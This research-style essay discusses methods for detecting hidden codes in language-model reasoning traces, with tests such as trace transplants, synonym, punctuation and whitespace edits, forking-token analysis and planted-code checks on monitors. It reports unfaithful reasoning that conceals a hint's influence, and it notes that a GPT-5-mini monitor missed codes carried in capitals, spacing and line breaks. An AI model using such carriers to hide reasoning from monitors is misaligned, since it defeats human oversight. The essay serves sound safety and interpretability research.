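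*Thought Branches* counts both handwritten sentences and sentences from another context as off-policy, because the model would not plausibly have produced them at that point. If a code is perfectly reliable, the model never produces the flipped wording, so on-policy resampling cannot test it at any sample size. Off-policy text can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the code, so a forced edit needs a control edit for comparison.

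### Moving a trace away from its hint

*Thought Branches* includes an experiment that moves whole stretches of a trace from one state into another, but it does not hold their meaning fixed. The researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Each question had a plain version and a version with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model answered each version 100 times.

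Hints of this kind fail to change a model's response more than 80 per cent of the time, so the researchers kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they picked by hand one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the trace's first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

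The hint could now affect the answer only through the copied text. Ordinary resampling would have left the hint in the prompt, where the model could use it again in every rollout. A code that reliably recorded the hint would still work after the text was copied, because the same model would be using it.

As the researchers copied more of the trace, the hinted answer became more common, usually gradually rather than at a single sentence. *Thought Branches* calls the effect subtle because the model did not immediately backtrack when it started from the middle of biased reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (July 2025), an earlier account of the experiment with 30 problems, says that the first eight sentences of a 30-sentence trace might raise the rate of the hinted answer from 10 to 30 per cent.

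The rise is partly a result of how the researchers chose the traces. Each one ended in the hinted answer, so the rate had to be high by the last sentence. The gradual shape is more informative, but *Thought Branches* doesn't compare it with the shape for unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. Any trace that reaches B through many sentences of reasoning might produce a similar curve.

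*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* also compares traces produced with and without a hint in the prompt. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Reasoning models often write "Wait" just before they reconsider a step. Words such as "maybe" and "alternatively" were also less common in hinted traces. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65 to 75 per cent accuracy.

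### Why a biased selection is not a code

A model writing a trace repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back over a step. A hint can shift each choice slightly, and the researchers call this "nudged reasoning". *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of a sentence favouring one answer that has a 5 per cent chance of appearing without the hint and 10 per cent with it. These figures are illustrative, and the researchers say they had not systematically tested the size of such shifts.

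In this example, the sentence is twice as likely to appear in a trace with the hint as in one without it. A trace containing five independent sentences of this kind would be 32 times as likely with the hint as without it. A trace can therefore contain a lot of information about a hint it never mentions.

That information may not be a code. In a code, a feature of the text affects the answer in a way that the text's ordinary meaning does not explain. Here the ordinary meaning may explain the effect, because a fact in favour of B makes B more plausible to any reader, and a trace in which the model reconsiders less often leaves more errors uncorrected. A monitor can read every step of the argument but cannot see why the model selected those steps. When the researchers informally asked other models to find the flaw in hinted traces, smaller models consistently found none. Even frontier models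 often agreed with the faulty reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

The transplant copied the hinted traces word for word, so any signal in their synonyms or punctuation moved along with their arguments. It therefore does not prove that content alone made the hinted answer more common. A code spread thinly over many sentences would also produce a gradual rise. The drop in "Wait" favours an explanation without a code, since less backtracking would itself leave more errors uncorrected. The researchers could have tested directly whether wording mattered by rewording the copied sentences before the model continued. If the hinted answer had remained just as common, its rise would have come from the content.

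*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reaches a similar result with causal mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. Traces written under a professor hint significantly affected the answer even when they did not mention the hint, partly by making the other options less likely. This analysis also measures the trace as a whole, so it cannot separate arguments from wording.

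*Thought Branches* found a comparable pattern in its résumé study, which changed only the applicant's name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The kinds of sentences that the model wrote more often for the Black female candidate than for the White male candidate tended to be ones that raised the chance of an interview, although the correlation was only 0.25.

In a separate regression without resampling, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between the two candidates. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. These results concern the topics that appear in a model's reasoning, not the choice of synonyms.

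### The closest tests on ordinary traces

No published study appears to have run same-meaning resampling sentence by sentence on ordinary reasoning traces. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* discusses a broader property, paraphrase invariance, which a model has if rewording its reasoning makes no difference. The paper says it is "not totally clear" how far current models have this property and recommends that AI companies measure it.

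The closest study, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026), compares whole traces. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired traces from the same model that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They did not rewrite any traces, so both traces in a pair were text the model had produced from the same prompt.

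On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer traces were on average 0.5 percentage points less accurate across 13 independently trained reasoning models. In the R1-Distill family, which includes the model from the transplant experiment, they were 1.9 points more accurate. Wang and Reid had another language model label the extra text in the longer traces. Elaboration and restatement did not distinguish the longer traces that did better than their shorter counterparts from those that did worse. Checks of earlier work did, at least in R1-Distill, where they were more common in the longer traces that did better.

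This is some evidence that saying the same thing at greater length makes little difference. It is weaker evidence about whether wording carries hidden information, because a model could encode information in synonyms or line breaks without changing the length. Both traces in a pair also start from the same prompt, so a model that reliably encoded something about the question could write the same signal in each. Having the same plan is also a looser standard than having the same meaning, and the language model that matched the traces received them with the numbers masked, so a pair could contain different intermediate results.

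A test on single sentences would also need to target steps that the model uses. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, a core of steps selected using the model's activations was enough to reach the correct answer. This core averaged 18 to 31 per cent of the steps leading up to that answer, depending on the model and problem set. Rewording a step outside the core could leave the answer unchanged simply because the model did not need that step.

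## Which small edits remove which kinds of hidden signal?

A forced edit flips a hidden signal only if it changes the feature that carries the signal. An experimenter who doesn't know which feature that is can edit one kind of feature at a time. For example, they can change only the optional commas in a stretch of the trace, then let the model continue from the end of that stretch. If the answers change by more than sampling noise, the comma edits caused the change.

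### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | Carrier it removes | Carriers it leaves | How to check the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap synonyms and stock phrases | choice of the swapped words | all other words, punctuation, layout, order of ideas | a second model compares the claims, and a program compares the numbers |
| Change optional punctuation | commas, colons, dashes | words, capitals, layout, order of ideas | a program confirms that words and numbers match, and a reader checks the grammar |
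| Normalise capitals and markdown | case, bold, italics, headings | words, punctuation, spacing, order of ideas | a program ignores case and markup and compares the rest |
| Collapse whitespace and line breaks | length of gaps, number of breaks | every visible character | a program deletes all blank space from both versions and compares them |
| Change list style | bullets, numbers or dashes | wording and order of the items | a program matches the items one to one |

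Synonym swaps are the hardest edits to check, because few words are interchangeable in every context. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check to let a small model write most of a large model's reasoning. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the large model finished the sentence from each token, and a third model judged whether the two sentences differed in meaning. Over 7.6 million tokens, the choices differed at 10.8 per cent of positions but changed the meaning at only 4.9 per cent. The other differences were variations such as "let's" and "let us".

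Fu and colleagues then built traces that used the small model's token where it preserved the meaning and the large model's token where it didn't. These mixed traces led to correct answers on 16 of 17 competition problems that the large model had solved. This is slight evidence against a code in the large model's word choice, since a smaller model would be unlikely to reproduce one. But the two models belong to the same family and may choose words in similar ways, and counting correct answers can miss smaller effects.

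Punctuation edits need an exception for numbers. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) varied privileged information in the prompt, such as whether a reference solution was correct, and measured how much the likelihood of each token in a trace changed. The likelihoods of commas and full stops changed strongly when they punctuated sentences, but hardly at all when they separated digits or marked a decimal point. An edit that deleted every full stop would also turn 9.8 into 98. Number formatting is a surface feature too, since the comma in 1,257 is optional, but it needs a separate edit.

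An accidental change to a number could easily mask a hidden signal. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the final answer responds to tiny changes in the activations at each token of an arithmetic trace. Some digits had far more influence than operators or ordinary words.

Editing capitals or markdown can also change the meaning of a trace. In algebra, x and X may be different variables, and an asterisk may mean multiplication instead of bold type. In code, indentation can change what the program does, so whitespace edits should exclude code.

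Collapsing whitespace also deletes tokens at which the model may have been computing. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave models accounts of ethical disputes, with and without a user remark that the account's author was in the wrong. They held the response fixed and replaced the activations at chosen tokens with those from the other version of the prompt. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, replacing only the activations at line breaks and indents closed 11.4 per cent of the gap between the model's predictions under the two prompts.

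The response had the same spacing in both cases, so the information was in the activations, not in the choice of spacing. If a model relies on such activations, deleting its line breaks could change the answer even though the spacing contains no code. Replacing double line breaks with single ones is a gentler edit because it usually leaves a token at each break.

Changing a list's style works best when it only swaps bullets and dashes. Turning a list into prose requires new connecting words, and removing the numbers from a numbered list can break a later reference to "step 3".

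If an edit doesn't change the answers, the model probably didn't depend on information stored in the edited feature, though the effect may be too small to detect with the number of rollouts used. How much a null result rules out depends on how completely the edit covered the feature. A program can collapse every gap or lowercase every eligible capital, so a null result for spacing or capitalization applies to the whole edited passage. A null result for synonyms applies only to the words the experimenter replaced, and one for punctuation applies only to the optional marks. A null result for list style rules out information in the markers, but not in the order or number of items. In every case, the same information might also be stored in another feature, or the model might recompute it from the prompt.

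### One trace in four versions

Suppose a shop has four boxes of 12 pens, sells 15 and then receives 9 more. The question is whether it can fill an order for 40. It can, because it has 42, but neither that total nor the size of the delivery appears in the trace below.

| | Original | Other words | Fewer commas | Plain layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens. | Four boxes of 12 come to 48 pens. | Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens. | Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens. |
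| 2 | The shop sells 15, so 33 remain. [blank line] | The shop sells 15, so 33 are left. [blank line] | The shop sells 15 so 33 remain. [blank line] | The shop sells 15, so 33 remain. |
| 3 | Next, I need to add the delivery. | Now, I have to add the delivery. | Next I need to add the delivery. | Next, I need to add the delivery. |
| 4 | That gives the new total. [blank line] | That produces the new total. [blank line] | That gives the new total. [blank line] | That gives the new total. |
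| 5 | Finally, I compare it with 40. | Lastly, I compare it with 40. | Finally I compare it with 40. | Finally, I compare it with 40. |

The edit in this example can leave part of a signal behind. "Now" begins with the same letter as "Next", so a signal in the first letters of sentences would survive at that point. The monitor instructions in *NEST* (2026) list first-letter patterns as a sign of hidden encoding, along with forced wording, unusual spacing and invisible characters. A whitespace edit should therefore remove invisible characters as well as ordinary gaps.

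Suppose 90 per cent of rollouts from the original trace end in "yes". Changing the words leaves the rate at 89 per cent, and removing commas leaves it at 91, but removing the blank lines lowers it to 60. The blank lines might have held information about the total, or the model might reason less well from a solid paragraph.

If none of the edits had changed the rate, the trace could still have contained a code, because the model can calculate 48 − 15 + 9 from the prompt at the end, without a stored total. A problem with a longer calculation would be a better test.

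### Setting, scrambling and exchanging a feature

Normalising sets every instance of a feature to one value, as the plain layout does. Randomising sets each instance by chance, for example by placing the blank lines at random. Swapping copies the feature from a run in which the model had a different hidden state.

In the pens example, the experimenter could create that run by changing the delivery from 9 pens to 3. The total would then be 36, so the answer would be "no". All five sentences would still be true, and the model might write them again with its blank lines in other places. The swap puts those blank lines into the original trace without changing its prompt or words.

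Let f(s) be the value of the feature that the model writes in state s, and let A(v) be the distribution of answers when the feature has the value v and nothing else changes. The original trace gives A(f(s)), and the three operations change it as follows:

normalising: A(f(s)) → A(c), where c is the chosen constant

randomising: A(f(s)) → the average of A(v) over the values drawn

swapping: A(f(s)) → A(f(s′)), where s′ is the state of the other run

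The experimenter doesn't know the code, so they can't predict which answer the model will associate with c. A layout with no blank lines may match neither state, and the model might then guess, recalculate the total or treat the layout as "no". If the trace already had the value c, normalising changes nothing. Randomising mixes the effects of several values, and the experimenter can't predict which answer, if any, their average will favour.

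A swap uses a value that the model has already written for s′. The experimenter chose s′ by setting the delivery to 3, so "no" should become more common. The reverse swap, which puts the original blank lines into the trace from the smaller delivery, should make "yes" more common. An edit that merely confused the model should not push each problem towards the other's answer. The experimenter can also copy the layout from a run with a delivery of 12, where the shop has 45 pens and the answer is still "yes". This should hardly change how often the model answers "yes".

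Predicting which way an edit will change the answer is valuable because small changes can alter an answer even when the text contains no hidden code. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports an example using words in the prompt rather than the trace. The researchers took arithmetic problems in which they had found a seemingly inert word and suppressed that word inside Qwen-3.5-4B. The final answer changed in 23 per cent of cases. In 13.5 per cent it went from wrong to right, and in 4.6 per cent from right to wrong.

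Swapping requires two traces that line up. A different hidden state usually leads to different sentences, and it is then unclear where one trace's line breaks should go in the other. Normalising and randomising need only the original trace, so they are better suited to a first search across many features. Randomising also lets the experimenter vary several features independently and compare the rollouts.

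### What single-token substitution has found

Researchers have studied the effect of small changes most closely at the level of single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that text generation contains "forking tokens", where substituting another token the model could plausibly have chosen leads to very different text and a different distribution of answers.

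Their method starts from one response, the base path, which GPT-3.5 wrote by taking the most likely token at each step. At every position t they tried up to ten alternatives, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. Let oₜ,w be the distribution of final answers when the token at position t is w. The outcome distribution at that position is

oₜ = Σ p(w | base path before t) oₜ,w

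with the sum running over the tokens tried.

Plotting oₜ along the response shows when the language model became committed to an answer. The researchers then used a statistical model to look for change points, where the distribution jumps and stays in its new position. In a second analysis, they estimated how likely the language model was to complete a response without sampling an alternative that led to very different answers.

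Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Change points appeared in 63 per cent of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, in 27 to 43 per cent on mathematics and question answering, and in none on a coin-flip puzzle. In the second analysis, the average chance of getting through a response was only 18 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 20 per cent on the coin-flip puzzle, where the model usually seemed certain from the start. The two measures were almost uncorrelated across responses. The researchers conclude that the measures identify different forks, but the coin-flip result is a reason to treat the low survival figures with caution.

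Many forks were words or numbers with obvious consequences. In one response, the final answer was uncertain until the model named an actress, after which the model settled on a wrong answer. In a physics problem, the distribution of answers collapsed when the model wrote the first digit of its result. Other forks, such as space characters, were harder to explain. In one GSM8K problem, where the correct answer was 21, the model's most common answer was $3,528 if it opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by".

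A fork at a bracket doesn't show that the bracket holds hidden information, because the bracket may have changed the answer through the words the model wrote after it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example with a comma. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When an intervention on its activations made it write "invited" instead, it included the host and reached the correct answer. The paper presents this and two similar cases as illustrations, not as a causal analysis, but in each one a reader could see what the incorrect solution had left out.

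Real forks are also rarer than 30 samples per alternative might suggest. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions, using 200 samples per alternative and 1,000 for a few closer checks. The curves became smooth apart from a few sharp jumps, which showed that most of the movement from token to token had been sampling noise. The responses were short and the models small, so longer traces may behave differently, but changing one comma will probably have no effect in most places.

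Other studies reached different conclusions about which kinds of token are forks. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that forks in competition mathematics were mostly variables, operators and digits, and that 83 per cent of forks on one problem set were inside or just after a key step. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) studied models that decide whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. Models first trained on human-written explanations forked mostly at words such as "different" and "not", while the others forked at "but", "if" and "because".

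*Reasoning Pattern Matters* also found that uncertainty alone does not reliably identify forks. A model may assign similar probabilities to "company" and "company's" even when both lead to the same conclusion. The researchers therefore took the five most uncertain positions in each response, tried three alternatives at each and sampled ten continuations from every alternative. They counted a position as a fork only if more than half of the continuations from at least one alternative ended in a different answer. This rule removes harmless synonyms, but it would also discard a synonym that changed how often an answer appeared by 30 percentage points.

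Both ways of choosing substitutions would miss a code that the model uses reliably. If the model writes "Therefore" 98 per cent of the time in a given state, "So" can have a probability of at most 2 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold in *Forking Paths*. The position would also be too predictable to rank among the most uncertain.

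## How is a shift in the answer measured and traced to one place?

An experimenter can test whether an edit to a trace matters in two ways. One is to leave the rest of the trace as it was and calculate the probability the model now assigns to its original answer, which measures the edit's direct effect. The other is to delete everything after the edit and let the model continue to a new answer, which measures the total effect, including any changes the edit causes in the later text.

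### Direct and total effects

Let Q be the question and everything before the edit, e the original passage, e′ the edited passage, L the original text after it, and A the original answer. Then

direct effect = P(A | Q, e′, L) − P(A | Q, e, L)

total effect = P(A | Q, e′) − P(A | Q, e)

In the second line, the model writes the later text itself, so each probability is an average over the continuations it might produce and is estimated from rollouts. The direct effect needs no rollouts, because one pass through the model gives the probability of a fixed answer after a fixed text.

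The direct effect does not capture a signal that the model has already used in a later sentence. Suppose the blank lines in a trace record that a shop has enough pens for an order, and ten sentences later the model relies on them to write "There is enough stock." If the experimenter removes the blank lines but leaves that sentence in place, the answer stays "yes", so the direct effect is zero even though the blank lines decided the answer. If the model instead regenerates everything after the removed blank lines, it has to write the later sentence without the signal, and the answer can change.

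The total effect can miss a signal because the model can repair the damage. It may redo the calculation or write the same code again a few lines later. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that even a trace cut just before a jump in the answer's probability can contain enough for the model to derive the same answer again. A large direct effect with a small total effect therefore suggests that the model repaired the damage, while the reverse suggests that the signal affects the answer through the later text.

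*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) measures the total effect of inserting a hint into a model's reasoning. The researchers let each of three models continue from the hint and counted how often an expected element appeared in the response. They sampled 100 generations per query in each condition, the same number that *Thought Anchors* uses for each sentence.

### The Paraphrasability score

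*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* uses the direct approach for a whole trace. GPT-4o-mini rewords the trace, keeping its meaning and approximate length, and the researchers calculate the probability of the original answer after each version. With p₀ for the probability after the original trace and p₁ for the probability after the reworded one,

Paraphrasability = (ln p₁ − ln p₀) / −(ln p₁ + ln p₀)

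The score lies between −1 and 1. Zero means that rewording made no difference, and a negative score means that it made the original answer less likely. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is

(−1.204 + 0.105) / (1.204 + 0.105) ≈ −0.84

That seems reasonable for a drop of 60 percentage points, but the score behaves badly when the model is nearly certain.

| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in percentage points | Score |
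|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 60 | −0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 30 | −0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.2 | −0.50 |

A fall of two percentage points from 0.99 gets a more negative score than a fall of 30 points from 0.60, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. If r = ln p₁ / ln p₀, the formula reduces to (1 − r)/(1 + r), so any edit that triples the logarithm scores −0.50. When the probability is near 1, its logarithm is close to zero, so a small change in probability can triple it.

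This distortion matters because the paper selected tasks on which a model was more than 90 per cent accurate with a trace, and a model that is usually right may also be nearly certain of many of its answers. It affects rises as well as falls, so a rise from 0.97 to 0.99 scores +0.50. Harmless fluctuations may partly cancel in an average, but they widen the spread of scores and can hide a real shift.

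The researchers compared each model's scores with its scores from before training, which had similar distortions. This comparison identified models trained to write in a codebook. An investigator who receives a finished model may not have those earlier scores. Reporting the two probabilities next to the score would show whether −0.50 reflects a real change of answer or a small loss of confidence.

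Direct scoring keeps its general weakness even when the whole trace is reworded. If the model used a code and then stated the result in plain words, the paraphrase preserves that statement, so the answer stays probable.

### How many rollouts a shift requires

Estimating a total effect means counting answers, so the experimenter has to separate a real shift from chance. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of rollouts needed in each arm of the comparison is

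n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real shift. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Telling a rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent then takes

n = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 196

or about 200 rollouts per arm. That is about half the 392 needed when the starting rate is one half.

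Those 200 rollouts are enough for one planned test. An experimenter who tests each of 144 sentences at the 5 per cent level should expect about seven false alarms even if no sentence matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.035 per cent for each sentence. This raises z₁ to 3.58 and n to about 490. Two arms for every sentence then require about 141,000 rollouts. If the average rollout is half the length of a typical *Thought Anchors* trace, that is nearly 300 million tokens to analyse a single trace.

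The experimenter can halve the number of rollouts, to about 71,000, by making every edit before one fixed cut and always letting the model continue from that cut. All the edited versions can then share one unedited arm. But the text between an edit and the cut stays fixed, so the test can miss a signal that the model used in writing that text.

A study of many problems should compare the edited and unedited versions of each problem, since some problems are harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired comparisons, which also allows for several sampled answers per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that random variation among a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so sampling more answers per question helps a good deal. In one of its examples, averaging 36 answers per question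 makes it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large.

But several edits of the same problem should not be counted as separate problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent for an edited trace is to compare two batches of rollouts from the unedited version. If the analysis often reports a shift between those batches, something is wrong with the analysis.

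A test can miss a real shift, so *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence tests, with limits fixed in advance, to check whether any shift is small enough to ignore. If an experimenter sets the limit at five points and the true rate is 90 per cent with and without the edit, a standard equivalence test needs about 620 rollouts per arm for an 80 per cent chance of confirming that the shift is within the limit. That is about three times as many as the experimenter needed to detect a ten-point fall.

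### Searching by halves

If editing every sentence before the cut shifts the answer, the experimenter can search for the signal by halves instead of testing one sentence at a time. They first edit only sentences 1 to 72. If the answer shifts, the signal is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. They then edit half of the remaining candidates and repeat. The number of candidates falls from 144 to 72, 36, 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the search takes at most eight rounds.

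Software engineers use a related method to find the cause of a crash. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, an algorithm that cuts a failing test down to the part responsible. In the paper's case study, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced these to three. It also reduced 896 lines of HTML to the one line that caused the failure.

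A shift in a model's answers is a matter of probability, unlike a crash, which either happens or doesn't, and an error in one round sends the rest of the search into the wrong part of the trace. With 80 per cent power per round, a search that must detect a shift in all eight rounds succeeds only 17 per cent of the time. If an answer's frequency falls from 90 to 80 per cent, about 385 rollouts per version reduce the chance of error in each round to 2.5 per cent, and the chance of any error in eight rounds to at most 20 per cent. Eight edited versions and one shared unedited version then require about 3,500 rollouts, a twentieth of the number needed to test every sentence.

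The search also works only if the signal is in one place. Suppose sentences 20 and 110 record the same fact, and the model can use either. Editing the first half leaves the copy in sentence 110, so the answer doesn't shift and the experimenter moves to the second half. Edits there have no effect because the copy in sentence 20 has been restored. After each null result the experimenter moves to the later part, and the search ends at sentence 144, which doesn't record the fact.

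Two extra checks would reveal the mistake. Editing only sentence 144 would not shift the answer, and neither would editing the whole second half, even though editing both halves together does.

The search can also fail if parts of a code cancel out. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten instructions for AI agents, explains that the algorithm assumes a monotone test. Here, that means adding more edits to a set that shifts the answer never undoes the shift. But a model might store a fact in whether two sentences open with the same connective. Changing one connective would then flip the signal, but changing the other as well could restore it.

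### Restoring the original piece by piece

The reverse search starts from the fully edited trace and restores the original wording one part at a time. In the example with two copies, suppose the full edit lowers the rate of the original answer from 90 to 50 per cent. Restoring only sentences 1 to 72 brings back the copy in sentence 20 and returns the rate to 90 per cent. Restoring only sentences 73 to 144 brings back the copy in sentence 110 and has the same effect. Each half restores the rate on its own, so there must be at least two copies.

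The experimenter can then search each half separately, keeping everything outside it edited. Searching a half of 72 sentences takes at most seven rounds, so finding both copies takes up to 16 restored versions, including the two that tested the halves. If both copies were in the same half, the experimenter would discover this at a later split, provided they restored each part in turn at every split.

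Researchers who study a model's internal activations face the same choice, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* as noising versus denoising. Noising, like editing a trace, tests what breaks the model's behaviour, by putting activations from a corrupted run into a normal one. Denoising tests what restores the behaviour, by putting normal activations into a corrupted run. In their logic-gate example, if either of two components is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both and noising finds neither. If the model needs both (an AND gate), the reverse is true.

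| How the trace stores the signal | Edit one place in the original | Restore one place in the edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | answer shifts | answer returns |
| Two copies, either one enough | no shift | answer returns from either place |
| Two parts, both needed | answer shifts at either place | no return |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar result for an idealised model, in which inserting any one of several redundant carriers can flip a decision even though removing any single one changes nothing. In general, the size of the effect from inserting a carrier does not limit the size of the effect from removing it, or vice versa.

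Restoring sentences one after another without removing them again gives a misleading result when the model needs two parts of the trace together. The first part appears to do nothing because the original answer returns only when the experimenter restores the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this failure in step-by-step searches through a model's components, which recover only whichever of the two parts comes last. Both editing and restoring the same trace would reveal the pattern, since editing either part would shift the answer, but restoring either one alone would not bring it back.

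Duplication is rarely perfect, so a single edit may still have a detectable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when the main one fails, and cite a study in which they compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The remaining 30 per cent was usually still visible. If a second copy in a trace were similarly weaker than the first, a single edit would have a reduced effect instead of none, but detecting an effect 30 per cent as large takes roughly 11 times as many rollouts.

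### When the model does not need the trace

The prompt can also contain the information needed for the answer, and editing the trace doesn't remove it. If the model can work out the answer from the question alone, it can ignore a damaged signal in the trace, and both searches will find nothing. A test for hidden information therefore needs tasks where the answer depends on the trace.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought* used three tasks that Qwen3-4B solved less than 20 per cent of the time without a trace and more than 90 per cent of the time with one. For example, its accuracy at counting the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate rose from 18 to 100 per cent. The researchers ran their tests on versions of a different model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. Dependence on the trace can differ between models, so experimenters should check it on the model they are testing.

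The paper's Necessity score compares the answer's probability after the trace with its probability when the model is prompted not to reason. Its formula has the same form as Paraphrasability's, with the sign reversed, and has the same weakness. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.99 with the trace and 0.97 without it scores +0.50, although it hardly needs the trace.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* shows how much the dependence varies. The researchers took 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut the trace there, and let the model continue. In GSM8K's school math problems, they changed a number or an operation. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they used false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong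 option was correct.

They then sorted 21,238 continuations into three groups. In silent bypass, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. In self-correction, it identified the error and corrected it. In error propagation, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

| Tasks | Accuracy before the edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
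| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The kind of error differed between GSM8K and the other two sets, so the researchers also compared tasks with the same kind of error. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of continuations on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9 per cent on GSM8K. False statements led to wrong answers in only 18.6 per cent of continuations on the same arithmetic, so the kind of error also mattered, at least on that task.

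The boundary between bypass and self-correction is much less certain than these percentages suggest. The researchers assigned the labels with a keyword rule and, for ambiguous cases, a language model. When the model relabelled every successful recovery under four versions of its instructions, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations classed 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections as bypass.

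Error propagation is the more reliable category, although the original labels probably overstate its frequency on the hardest tasks. In a small random subsample, its rate on BIG-Bench Hard was 24 per cent under the human labels, compared with 44 per cent under the original labels. The human labels gave 15 per cent on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the three datasets did not change.

These errors changed the meaning of a step, so they were much larger edits than swapping a synonym or deleting a comma. If Gemma still reaches the right answer on GSM8K about 96 per cent of the time after such an error, a comma edit that has no effect on the same problems is very weak evidence that the commas carry no information. The same edit is more informative on multistep arithmetic, where the model often follows the trace.

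Errors also propagated less often when they occurred later in the trace. The rate fell from 33.5 per cent for errors a quarter of the way through to 22.5 per cent for errors three quarters of the way through. By the later point, the earlier steps may already have supplied most of the information used for the answer. A null result near the end of a trace could therefore mean that the signal had already influenced the answer.

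The researchers also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found error propagation of only 2.7 to 16.8 per cent across the three sets. But they corrupted the numbered steps that this model writes after its reasoning section has ended. The low rates therefore don't show how the model would respond to an error inside the reasoning trace, which is the text one would edit to search for hidden carriers.

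## Do the tests find a hidden code when one was planted?

If a test finds no hidden code in a reasoning trace, that is evidence that there isn't one only if the test would probably have found it. Researchers can check this by planting a code in a trace and running the test on that trace.

Schulz and colleagues ran this kind of check on GPT-5-mini, which they used as a monitor. It scored answers to maths problems from 1 to 10 for material that had no purpose in the answer. It gave 94 per cent of the ordinary answers a score of 3 or less, and the share was the same after a program wrote random values into the answers' capital letters or spacing. When the program put the values in plain sight at the start, as digits or stray words, at most 4 per cent scored that low.

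Asking the monitor to look for hidden information helped only with some codes. Under a prompt that mentioned hidden information, 64 per cent of answers with a code in bold and similar markup scored 3 or less, compared with 91 per cent under the original prompt, although the two sets of answers came from different datasets. Answers with a code in line breaks always scored 3 or less.

A low score from this monitor is therefore good evidence against a clumsy insertion and no evidence against a code in capitals or spacing. More generally, let π be the probability, before the test, that a code is present. Let q be the chance that the test detects a code that is there, and f the chance of a false alarm. After a test that finds nothing,

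P(code | nothing found) = π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose π is 10 per cent and f is 5 per cent. If a test detects nine codes in ten, a negative result lowers the probability of a code to 1.2 per cent. If it detects only one in five, a negative result lowers the probability to 8.6 per cent. If q is no higher than f, a negative result doesn't lower the probability at all.

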